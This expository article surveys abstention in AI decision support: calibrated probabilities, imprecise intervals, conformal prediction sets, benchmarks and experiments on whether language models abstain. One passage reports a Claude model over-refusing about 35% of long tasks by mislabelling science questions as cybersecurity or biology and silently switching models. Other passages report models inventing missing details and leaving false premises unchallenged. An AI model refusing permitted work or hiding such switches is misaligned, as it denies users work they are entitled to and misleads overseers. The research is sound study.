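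She may need the probability again during the review. Suppose the cautious insurer's investigator finds a suspicious detail that is twice as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones. By Bayes' rule, this raises a 30% probability of fraud to 46% and an 80% probability to 89%. If the investigator must now make a final decision, the break-even point is 71%, so he should pay the first claim and stop the second. If he sees only the label "open", which was enough to send him the claims, he has to start both at the zone's average of 55%. The detail raises that to just under 71%, so he pays both, including the one he should stop.

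### Limits of the information argument

Blackwell's result applies to an ideal reader, who knows how often each signal comes true and can calculate the best response without effort. Overseers have limited time and memory. *Coarse Information Design* (2023) lists these limits, along with convenience, among the reasons people use letter grades, restaurant stars and safety categories.

On the hundred claims, the tough insurer gains 4, or 0.04 per claim, by using the probability instead of the cautious insurer's labels. If the extra effort of interpreting a number rather than reading a label is worth more than 4% of a review, the label is the better choice. But software that knows the insurer's costs could compute labels at the insurer's own thresholds, saving the effort without losing the gain. *Coarse Information Design* also finds that the best cut-offs depend on the shape of the user's payoffs,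 so limited attention alone does not justify the same categories for everyone.

Withholding information can improve a decision. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, model a teacher who leaves out some material so that a student pays more attention to what matters most. The gain comes from directing attention among several issues. A single probability of fraud concerns only one issue, so the model supports shortening a crowded report more than replacing one number with a label.

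Readers who take bad numbers at face value are a more serious exception. The timid model from the previous section halves every probability. If the cautious insurer applies its thresholds of 25% and 90% to those numbers, it pays claims whose true probability is 30%, reviews those at 95%, and its cost rises from 42 to 54. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, and describes an alternative that chooses both cut-offs to minimize the total cost of the resulting errors and abstentions. On the timid model's scores, cut-offs at 10% and 45% would bring the cost back to 42. A developer with good records can therefore make good labels from a badly calibrated score, but she could also use those records to correct the probabilities.

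The information argument also doesn't cover labels that aren't computed from the probability. Charoenphakdee and colleagues train a system to learn only which side of each threshold a case is on. They argue that modern neural networks often estimate probabilities badly and that the decision doesn't require a full estimate. A label learned this way could be more accurate than one computed from a poor probability. However, training fixes the abstention cost, so it can't be adjusted later the way Derner's penalties can.

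A label can also draw on evidence that the probability leaves out. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a model trained on examples marked "yes", "no" and "TBD", where "TBD" means that the evidence is insufficient. The model learns "TBD" as a separate answer, instead of giving it whenever its confidence in "yes" or "no" is low. Such a label could distinguish a claim with complete but evenly balanced evidence from one with almost no evidence, even if both had a 50% probability of fraud. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank this label below the probability, because nobody could compute it from the probability, but it doesn't rank the label above the probability either. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that seeing two signals is more informative than seeing one of them, so the best report for an ideal reader would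 contain both the probability and the "TBD".

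## What "indeterminate" can mean

The zones in the previous section contain cases whose probability is too close to call, given the overseer's costs. People also use words such as "open" and "indeterminate" for cases undecided for other reasons, and the right next step depends on the reason.

| Why the case is open | Example | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Whether a careful driver will have an accident next year | Decide on the odds, since a review would find nothing |
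| Missing evidence | A claim with no repair invoice | Get the invoice |
| Conflicting evidence | Two assessors disagree about whether a fire was deliberate | Find out which assessor is more reliable, or hire another |
| No determinate answer | "Is this settlement generous?" | Choose a standard, or ask a different question |
| Input unlike the training data | The first claim for a delivery drone | Ignore the model's probability and ask someone who knows drones |
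| Policy | A chatbot won't explain how a burglar bypassed an alarm | Use an authorized source, and infer nothing about the answer |

The model may still output "80%" for the drone claim. Its developer checked such numbers against past claims, none of which involved drones, so nobody knows how often they are right for drone claims. Researchers can partly test for this problem in language models by asking about things that don't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behavior on invented concepts reliably predicts its behavior on rare real ones.

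Policy refusals are easy to mistake for uncertainty. Anthropic expects the safety filters on its Claude Fable 5.1 model to block some harmless requests. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators reported that the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of long assignments. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", switched to another model partway through, and recorded this in a separate log. Somebody who read only the response would not have known a policy was involved.

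A system can also lose the reason for abstaining when it combines its own scores. In the framework that Wen and colleagues propose, each request gets separate scores for answerability, confidence and fit with human values. A zero on any score means full abstention. Otherwise, the scores are merged with a formula the designer picks. If that formula is a plain average, a badly posed question (0.3 for answerability, 1 for the rest) gets the same combined score as a hard one (0.3 for confidence, 1 for the rest), even though the user should rephrase the first and take the second to a better source. The chatbot can still explain the difference in its reply. Of the five kinds of abstention wording in the survey, disputing the question and admitting a lack of knowledge both give the reason, while "I can't assist" does not.

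### A coin and an unopened file

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If half of all claims of some type are fraudulent, a claim of that type should also get a 50% probability of fraud before anyone reads its file. Reading the file could change that probability a great deal, but studying the coin further would not change the chance of heads.

A probability of 50% leaves out what the economist John Maynard Keynes called the *weight* of an argument. Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* defines weight as the quantity of relevant evidence behind the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) contrasts weight with *balance*, which is how far the evidence favors one side. It adds that evidence can be balanced because there is too little of it or because different pieces point in different directions.

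Weight matters for deciding what to review. Suppose both kinds of error cost 1, and two claims each have a calibrated 50% probability of fraud. Investigators have exhausted every lead on the first. Nobody has read the file on the second, and past experience suggests that reading it will move the probability to either 5% or 95%. Deciding either claim now has an expected cost of 0.5. A review would reduce that cost to 0.05 for the second claim but leave it unchanged for the first, so the insurer should pay up to 0.45 to review the second and nothing to review the first. The cost formulas in the previous section don't include this difference because they are based on the assumption that a review is equally informative for every claim. A zone defined by probability alone would send both claims to the investigator.

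This is a good argument for a third state, but it only works against reporting a probability alone. The system could also report how far a review would be expected to move the probability, which is 45 points for the unread claim and zero for the exhausted one. An insurer with records of past reviews can estimate these shifts and check them. But the shift depends on the type of review. Reading the file might move the probability by 45 points and phoning the claimant by only five, so somebody has to specify which step the number describes. A label such as "needs more evidence" also depends on which step is meant, though this is harder to notice.

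### What intervals add and cost

The system could instead report an interval, such as "5% to 95%". The theory behind this option, *imprecise probability*, represents belief by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion. The lowest and highest opinions give the ends of the interval.

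The standard example is an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, while the probability of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue can justify both choices, because the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3. An interval for blue can justify both choices as a dislike of unknown odds. The encyclopedia also gives a rival explanation, that people suspect anyone offering such a bet of having an advantage.

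Probability intervals also distinguish indecision from indifference. An insurer that is indifferent between paying a claim and stopping it should pay if the claim becomes a dollar cheaper. But if its probability of fraud ranges from 5% to 95%, it may still be undecided after that change.

However, an interval doesn't tell the overseer what to do. If both errors cost the same, committee members whose probabilities are above 50% would stop the payment and those below would make it, so she needs another rule, such as guarding against the worst case. An interval also doesn't show why it is wide. An interval of 10% to 90% could come from two confident assessors who disagree or from a file that nobody has read. The insurer should question the assessors in the first case and read the file in the second.

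New evidence can even widen an interval, which philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose the committee members' probabilities that a claim is fraudulent range from 0 to 100%, and somebody tosses a fair coin out of sight. A reliable witness then says that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is fraudulent. A member who gave fraud 20% had put 10% on "heads and fraud" and 40% on "tails and honest". Only those two combinations remain, so this member must now give heads 10/50, or 20%. By the same calculation, every member's probability of heads now equals their probability of fraud, so the committee's probability of heads widens from exactly 50% to the full range from 0 to 100%. Critics often cite dilation as an objection to the theory, but Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar effects arise under a much broader class of theories.

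The philosopher Nicholas Smith discusses dilation alongside another problem, *belief inertia*, in which evidence fails to narrow the interval. If the committee includes every possible opinion, some members are extremely stubborn, and one might start out as if she had seen a million honest claims. After 100 real claims, 90 of them fraudulent, she still puts the chance of fraud below 0.01%, while an equally stubborn member at the other end still puts it above 99.99%. A developer can avoid this by leaving such members out, but then the width of the interval partly reflects the developer's choice of committee.

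### One scale or two

In the insurance example, "possible" marks a range on the probability scale. Thin evidence is a separate property, because it can occur anywhere on that scale. If 97% of claims of some type are fraudulent, a claim of that type is above the 90% threshold before anyone has read it. A coin toss has a middling probability even though everything relevant about it is known. If a system uses one word for both "possible" and "indeterminate", the overseer has to guess which is meant.

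Probabilities fit even less well when a question has no answer. For example, a probability for "Is this settlement generous?" can't be checked against an outcome until somebody chooses a standard for generosity. Widening the probability interval does not help, but a system could report a separate probability that the question has an answer.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether a model's ordinary confidence can identify unanswerable questions. He gave five fairly small language models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer. In most of the models, this confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, but it was poor at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67 (0.5 is chance). A detector trained on the models' internal activity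 scored 0.97 to 0.99. Much of that success came from the choice of questions, since a detector given only the question's text scored 0.87.

Wagner therefore repeated the test on questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption. Confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58, the trained detector scored 0.69 to 0.73, and asking the model directly whether the premise was sound scored 0.67 at best. But confidence scored 0.90 when he asked one model about invented countries, because the model was less confident about names it didn't recognize as real. Low confidence can thus reveal some unanswerable questions, but not those that a model answers fluently.

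Wagner limited the rate of answering unanswerable questions to 15% and the rate of wrong answers to 50%. Within those limits, an eight-billion-parameter model could give 75% of its correct answers with separate thresholds for answerability and confidence, compared with 31% with a single threshold on confidence. Merging the two signals into one score raised this to 81%, but the merged score no longer showed which kind of risk had led to an abstention. A single score may be enough to decide whether to answer, but the overseer needs both signals to know what to do afterwards.

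### How models do on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that are unanswerable. It groups the reasons for abstaining into six categories: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is subjective, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intent is unclear. In one example, an owner whose dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram asks how much to give but doesn't state the dog's weight, so a good response would ask for it.

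The models, from 2024 and early 2025, did well only on questions whose answers nobody knows. On one set of medical questions, they almost never abstained when they should have. Larger versions of the same model did hardly any better. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing detail. Their written reasoning included doubts that were missing from their final answers. Reasoning doesn't have to reduce abstention, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an improvement in its title.

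Newer models have improved unevenly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model avoided inventing things 93.8% of the time when a prompt referred to something missing, such as an attachment. On tasks that required an ability it lacked, the rate was 84.8%, up from 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Honesty about false premises rose only from 76% to 80%. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, likewise found that reasoning models left 26–42% of false assumptions unchallenged.

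Sathyanathan and colleagues also included claims with mixed evidence, for which the right response was to stay neutral. With reasoning switched on, the models did so only 4% to 18% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning reduced the rate from 18.5% to 5.0%. An overseer who relies on such a model to flag conflicting evidence would usually get a verdict instead.

*AbstentionBench* doesn't test whether a model can identify why it should abstain. Arora, Liu and colleagues point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) that it sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable, so a model loses credit for declining a solvable but very hard math problem. Ren, Wang and colleagues addressed this in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) by letting 18 models choose whether to answer a question, label it "data uncertain" (ambiguous or incomplete), or label it "model uncertain" (answerable,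 but beyond the model). The first label calls for a clarifying question and the second for a search or a calculator.

Most models were better at recognizing flawed questions than at recognizing their own limits. On questions of fact, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 on the first measure and 29 on the second. On math, the version of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning scored 85 for recognizing its limits, while the reasoning version scored zero, although the two solved about the same share of problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning teaches a model to expect a solution, so it attributes its failures to the question. A user would then waste time looking for missing details when the question was complete. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 80 on both measures in math, and asking models why they are abstaining reduced accuracy no more than allowing a plain "I don't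 know" did. Developers who want an abstention zone therefore have little to lose by separating flawed questions from the model's own limits.

### When scientific evidence is lacking

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a system for checking scientific claims. A language model breaks a claim into conditions that must all hold. For each condition, another model scores the strongest support and the strongest contradiction found in any sentence of the evidence. If neither score is high enough, the system returns "not enough information". If both are, it returns "refuted", because the researchers consider endorsing a false claim worse than rejecting a true one. A reader who sees "refuted" therefore can't tell whether the evidence contradicts the claim or studies disagree about it.

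The system then computes its confidence from the gap between the two scores and abstains if the gap is small. For a claim with a single condition, scores of 0.95 for support and 0.90 for contradiction leave a gap of 0.05, and scores of 0.03 and 0.02 leave a gap of 0.01. The system would probably abstain in both cases, although a scientist should compare the conflicting studies in the first case and look for a study in the second.

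Its results were poor when evidence was missing. A stripped-down version that always returned "not enough information" scored 100% on the set of scientific claims, which implies that none of the claims had sufficient evidence. The full system declared about 60% of them supported or refuted, and abstaining on the least confident fifth reduced the error rate to about 51%. On a set of biomedical questions, the same step raised the error rate for all six language models tested, for example from 51.5% to 56.0% with GPT-4o mini. The gap between support and contradiction predicted errors poorly, so the abstention zone removed too many correct answers.

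## Conformal prediction and what its guarantee covers

A confidence score that predicts errors badly, like the one in the evidence-checking system just described, is a weak basis for an abstention zone. *Conformal prediction*, a method from the late 1990s, can still use such a score to produce a *prediction set* with a guarantee. The set is a list of answers built to contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. When only two answers are possible, a set containing both is an abstention. The developer therefore gets an abstention zone by choosing an error rate, without assigning a penalty to errors or reviews.

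### From scores to sets

Hullman and colleagues describe the common version, *split* conformal prediction. It needs a *calibration set* of cases whose outcomes are known and which the developer did not use to train the model.

1. The developer chooses a score for how badly an answer fits a case. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
2. She computes the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration cases.
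3. She sorts these scores from smallest to largest and multiplies n + 1 by 1 minus the error rate. The result, rounded up, is the position of the cut-off in the list.
4. For each new case, she puts every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off into the prediction set.

With 99 calibration claims and an error rate of 10%, the position is 0.9 × 100, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.62. Every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.38 then enters the set:

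| Model's probability of fraud | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| Below 0.38 | not fraudulent |
| 0.38 to 0.62 | fraudulent, not fraudulent |
| Above 0.62 | fraudulent |

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If a new claim comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among them. In 90 of those places the score is at or below the cut-off, so the set contains the true answer. This argument assumes nothing about the model, but it requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. The developer also needs enough cases, at least 99 for an error rate of 1%. With fewer, the cut-off's position would be past the end of the list of scores, and every set would have to contain every answer.

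A very accurate model can produce a cut-off below 0.5. If the 90th smallest score is 0.40, an answer needs a probability of at least 60% to enter the set. A claim with a 55% probability of fraud then gets an empty set, because neither answer reaches 60%.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats both two-answer sets and empty sets as abstentions. It describes a two-answer set as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty, meaning that the case is unlike the training data. But an empty set points to novelty only if the score measures how unfamiliar a case is. With the score used here, empty sets go to claims between 40% and 60%, which are the evenly balanced ones.

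The guarantee can hold even when the model is bad, but the output is then less useful. Suppose the hundred insurance claims from earlier sections serve as the calibration set, and the next hundred claims look the same. With the calibrated model and a 10% error rate, the cut-off is 0.30. Every claim gets a single answer, and 91 of the answers are right. The timid model, which halves every probability, has a cut-off of 0.60. It leaves 30 claims open and labels the other 70 "not fraudulent", six of them wrongly. Its sets contain the truth for 94 claims, so the guarantee still holds. But the insurer has 30 claims left to review instead of none, and the system never identifies a fraud.

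### Errors among the committed answers

If the sets are 90% reliable, the 90% is their *set coverage*, the share of all sets that contain the true answer. A set with both answers always contains the true one, so it always counts toward that share. An overseer may assume that a claim labeled "fraudulent" therefore has a 90% chance of being fraudulent, but this is usually wrong.

Suppose that out of 1,000 claims, 300 get both answers and none gets an empty set. An error rate of 10% means 100 errors. A set with both answers always includes the correct one, so all 100 errors are among the 700 claims with a single answer, and about 14% of those answers are wrong. If half the claims got both answers, 20% of the single answers would be wrong.

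Empty sets have the opposite effect, because they always count as errors. In a yes/no task,

share of single answers that are wrong = (error rate − share of empty sets) ÷ share of single answers

If 4% of claims got empty sets and the rest got single answers, about 6% of the single answers would be wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues report that several earlier papers gave different formulas for the error rate of single answers, none of them quite correct for the setting in which the papers used it.

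The developer can't simply choose a 7% error rate to get 10% errors among 700 single answers, because lowering the error rate raises the cut-off and gives more claims both answers.

### Averages, individual cases and new data

The guarantee applies to average coverage across all cases, so coverage can still differ widely between groups. When the calibrated model gives each of the hundred claims a single answer, it is wrong about nine. Six of those are among the 33 fraudulent claims, so set coverage is 82% for fraudulent claims and 96% for honest ones.

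Overseers would prefer a guarantee for the particular claim in front of them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that such a guarantee is impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions. Hullman and colleagues find that some applied papers still call prediction sets "personalized" or "individualized". They compare this to a well-known mistake about 95% confidence intervals. Even researchers often think the 95% applies to the one interval they have computed.

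With more data, developers can get a guarantee for each group on a list or for each answer. To promise 90% set coverage for frauds and honest claims separately, the developer computes one cut-off from the frauds and another from the honest claims. With a hundred calibration claims, only 33 are frauds, and the cut-off for frauds rises so high that "fraudulent" enters every set, leaving seventy claims open. With a thousand claims in the same proportions, only the claims at 30% are open, a tenth of the total.

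The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky draw of 99 claims can produce a cut-off that is too low, and the error lasts for as long as the system uses that cut-off. The set coverage a developer gets varies across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points for 99 claims and about 0.3 points for 9,999.

All of this holds only while new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose fraudsters learn to imitate honest customers, so that ten of the 60 claims at 5% are fraudulent instead of three. The calibrated model's errors rise from nine to 16, and set coverage falls from 91% to 84%. Its sets don't change, so an overseer who saw only the sets would not notice the drop.

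A change that lowers the model's confidence does less harm. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, calibrated an image classifier on clean photographs, then tested it on photographs with added blur, frost or snow. For hard images, the median set grew from 15 labels to between 41 and 63, depending on the effect. Coverage on the altered images tended to stay near 80%, against a target of 95%. Hullman and colleagues point to methods that correct for such changes by reweighting the calibration cases or by moving the cut-off as errors come in. Reweighting requires some knowledge of what has changed. Moving the cut-off works only if the true answers arrive soon enough, and an insurer may not discover a fraud for months.

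### Limiting the errors among the answers given

A prediction set is rarely practical for a chatbot because the same answer can be worded in too many ways. Researchers have instead adapted conformal prediction to decide whether a language model should answer.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version that used agreement between answers as the confidence score. Google's Gemini Pro answered each question once and then ten more times, and the system abstained if too few of the extra answers matched the first. For each possible threshold, the researchers counted the wrong answers the system would have given on the calibration questions, added 1, and divided by the number of calibration questions plus 1. They picked the lowest threshold at which the result stayed within the target. With 99 calibration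 questions and a 5% target, the system could give at most four wrong answers on those questions.

This limits wrong answers as a share of all *questions*. With a 5% limit, a system that answers half the questions can get 10% of its answers wrong, and one that answers a tenth of them can get half wrong. The overseer has the same problem as with prediction sets, since abstentions count as successes.

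Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that a limit on errors among the answers given is more useful, because users can already see whether the model has answered. In their method, the developer chooses how often the model should answer and computes a lower limit on how often those answers will be right. Suppose a model gets 60% of the calibration questions right, and the developer lets it answer the half on which it is most confident. If that half includes 75% of the questions the model gets right, the limit is about 0.75 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 90%. The 60% is an estimate from a sample, but the calculation treats it as exact, so the true limit could be somewhat lower when there are few calibration questions.

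The example also shows why the method needs a good confidence score. If the model's confidence were useless, the answered half would include only half of the questions it gets right, and the limit would be 60%, the same as with no abstention. Xu and colleagues built a score from measurements of how strongly the model's stored knowledge changes its internal activity as it writes. On six sets of questions, the score's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.71 to 0.86 with a small Gemma model, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a score based on token probabilities. On average, 75% of the answers given were correct, but the method does not guarantee that rate on other questions.

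*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a method that lets the developer set a target error rate for the answers the system gives. For each possible threshold, the method counts how many calibration questions the system would have answered and how many of those answers were wrong. From these counts, it computes an upper confidence limit, a value that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. The system then uses the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping this limit within the target. *COIN* (2025) had already used the same kind of limit.

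The safety margin can be large. A system that made no mistakes on the calibration questions would still need 59 answers before the developer could be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%. But leaving out the margin is risky. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) reports that two simple rules without a margin exceeded a 15% error target in 61% to 93% of runs. Methods with a margin kept their error rates low but answered fewer questions.

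Dong and Shinnou tested seven language models from 2023 and 2024. They split the questions at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. The results below are for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on trivia questions, using the tighter of the two limits they tried.

| Model size (parameters) | Error rate if it always answers | Coverage at a 5% error target | Coverage at a 10% error target | Runs with no usable threshold at 5% |
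|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 8.8% | 62% | nearly 100% | 0 of 100 |
| 7 billion | 12.5% | 39% | 83% | 4 of 100 |
| 3 billion | 16.3% | 24% | 52% | 34 of 100 |

To meet the 5% target, the largest model would abstain on 38% of questions, which would cut its error rate from 8.8% to about 4%. For the smallest model, a third of the runs found no threshold that met the target. Reporting that a target is out of reach is useful because it stops a developer from promising an accuracy that the model can't achieve.

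The target is less dependable when most runs fail to find a threshold. On a test of common sense, only 14 of 100 runs with another model, Vicuna-13B, found a threshold for the 5% target, and their average error rate was 5.5%. Those runs probably had unusually easy calibration questions. The theorem allows for this because it limits the chance of a bad threshold across *all* runs, including those that find none. It also requires a wider margin when the developer tries many thresholds. The theorem does not strictly cover Dong and Shinnou's results, because they left out that correction, reasoning that the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold.

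Every such guarantee also depends on how answers are graded. Dong and Shinnou counted a trivia answer as correct if a program rated its similarity to the reference answer at least 0.6. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked their own grading by hand. On a set of questions with long answers, a common measure based on shared words misjudged 45 of 100 cases, too many for a 5% error guarantee to mean much. They replaced it with a language model that misjudged four.

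The same approach can work without access to a model's internal scores. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin combined seven sets of language-model outputs to check quotations from the Qur'an and the Hadith, abstaining when the outputs disagreed. The system abstained on 44% of the quotations and reached 94% accuracy on the rest.

A limit on the average error can still produce a poor abstention zone. On the hundred claims, the calibrated model meets a 10% error target without abstaining, because its very accurate answers at 5% and 95% offset the doubtful ones in the average. Yet the cautious insurer would cut its total cost from 54 to 42 by reviewing the 20 doubtful claims.

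### What an overseer can do with a set

Hullman and colleagues point out that a prediction set does not show which of its members is more likely, so a set of two answers hides the same differences between claims as the label "possible". Even an overseer who knows how bad each kind of mistake would be has no single best way to use a set unless she also knows how often each answer was true when that set appeared.

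Hullman and colleagues describe several ways a decision maker might use a prediction set. She might form her own opinion and check whether it is in the set, or consider only the answers in the set. If she treats those answers as equally likely, she ignores anything she knows about how common each one is. Clinicians in one interview study said they would use sets to rule out dangerous conditions before choosing a treatment. The missing probabilities matter less for that purpose, because a doctor may want to act on a deadly disease even if it is the least likely on the list.

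A set is the right report for one kind of overseer, someone who wants to limit her worst losses. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that if she knows only the set and its error rate, she should pick the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. For the cautious insurer, stopping a payment costs at most 10, paying costs at most 4 and a review costs 1, so it should review every claim with a two-answer set. It would do so even if past records showed that most claims with that set were honest.

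### Experiments with people

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether conformal sets, which vary in size, help people more than lists of fixed length. Each of 450 people did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. Each task had 10 or 20 possible answers. One third of the participants had no help, one third saw the model's three most likely answers, and one third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the lists and sets so that both contained the true answer about equally often, and told participants how often that was.

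People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given fixed three-answer lists on all three tasks. The differences were moderate, at 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. Conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

Much of the benefit of the conformal sets came from those with a single answer, and less came from longer sets warning people that the system was uncertain. When the researchers made the sets for the emotion task slightly larger, from an average of 2.49 answers to 2.77, people's accuracy fell to 56.9%. They did about as well as before on sets of any given size, but accuracy fell because fewer sets had only one answer.

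The model alone did better than people who had its help on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time. Nobody in the experiment saw probabilities, so the results can't show whether sets are better or worse than probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to that comparison. They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels. Participants saw no predictions, the model's top prediction with its probability, its top ten predictions with their probabilities, or a conformal set. The sets listed the most likely labels first but gave no numbers. Twelve of each person's 16 images were damaged. The table gives estimates of how often people chose the right label.

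| Images | Average labels in set | Top prediction with probability | Top ten with probabilities | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, damaged | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, clean, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Hard, damaged, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, damaged, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

People did better with probabilities when the model was reliable and with sets when it was not. On the hard damaged images, the model's top prediction was almost always wrong and its top ten often left out the true label, but the conformal sets contained it for 90% of these images. The sets therefore had an advantage in content as well as format. The method did not guarantee the 90%, because the researchers had selected the images.

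On the easy damaged images, both the top ten and the conformal sets always contained the true label, but participants were about six points more accurate with the top ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probabilities may have helped people find the right label, though the margins of error overlap and the lists also differed in length.

Showing people no predictions sometimes worked as well as showing them prediction sets. On the hard damaged images with the largest sets, people with no predictions were right 52.2% of the time, about as often as people shown sets of around 91 labels and much more often than people shown the top prediction. But on the hard damaged images with smaller sets, people with no predictions were right only 23.6% of the time, and people shown 30 labels were nearly twice as accurate.

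That gain came from narrowing down a thousand labels. A set containing both answers to a yes/no question rules out neither, so it could not give the same help to an overseer deciding whether a claim is fraudulent. Even a useful set may not help people who ignore it. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez in which people choosing among 16 labels tended to be more accurate when they could pick only from the prediction set than when they could pick any label.

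## Whether language models abstain when their confidence is low

The systems in the previous section measured a language model's confidence from outside and applied a threshold to it. A chatbot can also abstain on its own by answering "I don't know". If it did so whenever its confidence was too low for the stakes, overseers could have abstention zones without extra software or special training.

### Confidence predicts which questions a model leaves open

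In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a four-phase experiment, mainly on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the first phase, GPT-4o had to choose one of four answers to each of 1,000 factual questions. The researchers measured its confidence by the probability it gave its choice, after calibrating those probabilities on a separate set of questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the 1,000 questions right. On the separate set, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90.

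In the second phase, the researchers added abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer (they all did) and that "it's better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, the question's wording or the ease of looking up the answer.

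GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and it shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose. The fitted curve implies that it would still abstain about a quarter of the time at 97% confidence and answer about a quarter of the time at 57%.

In the third phase, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B to test whether confidence affects abstention. They first compared the model's activity on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. Pushing the activity toward the high-confidence pattern reduced abstention from its normal rate of 28.2% to 7.0%, and pushing it the other way raised abstention to 66.5%. However, they had picked the 50 questions by how strongly the model favored its best answer over abstaining, so the pattern may partly represent a tendency to abstain.

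In the fourth phase, the prompt included a confidence threshold, such as 60%, and an instruction to abstain below it. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, but GPT-4o was too cautious. At 80% confidence, it should have answered whenever the threshold was below 80%, but it had only a 50% chance of answering when the threshold was 46%.

GPT-4o's own abstention zone was also inefficient. Abstaining raised its accuracy on the questions it answered only from 63.7% to 69.1%, and it withheld more right answers than wrong ones. If the AUROC of 0.90 held for these questions, GPT-4o would have gotten at least 81% right by answering the same number of questions but choosing those with the highest confidence.

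We can infer little from these results about how often models abstain in general. Kumaran and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. In the fourth phase, Gemma mostly ignored the original instruction, so they tried 20 paraphrases of it and kept the one that worked best.

### Higher penalties barely change behavior

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, the *error penalty*. A model with probability c of being right can expect c − (1 − c) × λ points from answering. This is above zero only if

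c > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for a penalty of 10, and 99% for a penalty of 100. A chatbot that is 70% confident that a policy covers storm damage should therefore answer if the penalty is 1 and abstain if it is 10.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash on three sets of questions, from school math to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which varied up to 100. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

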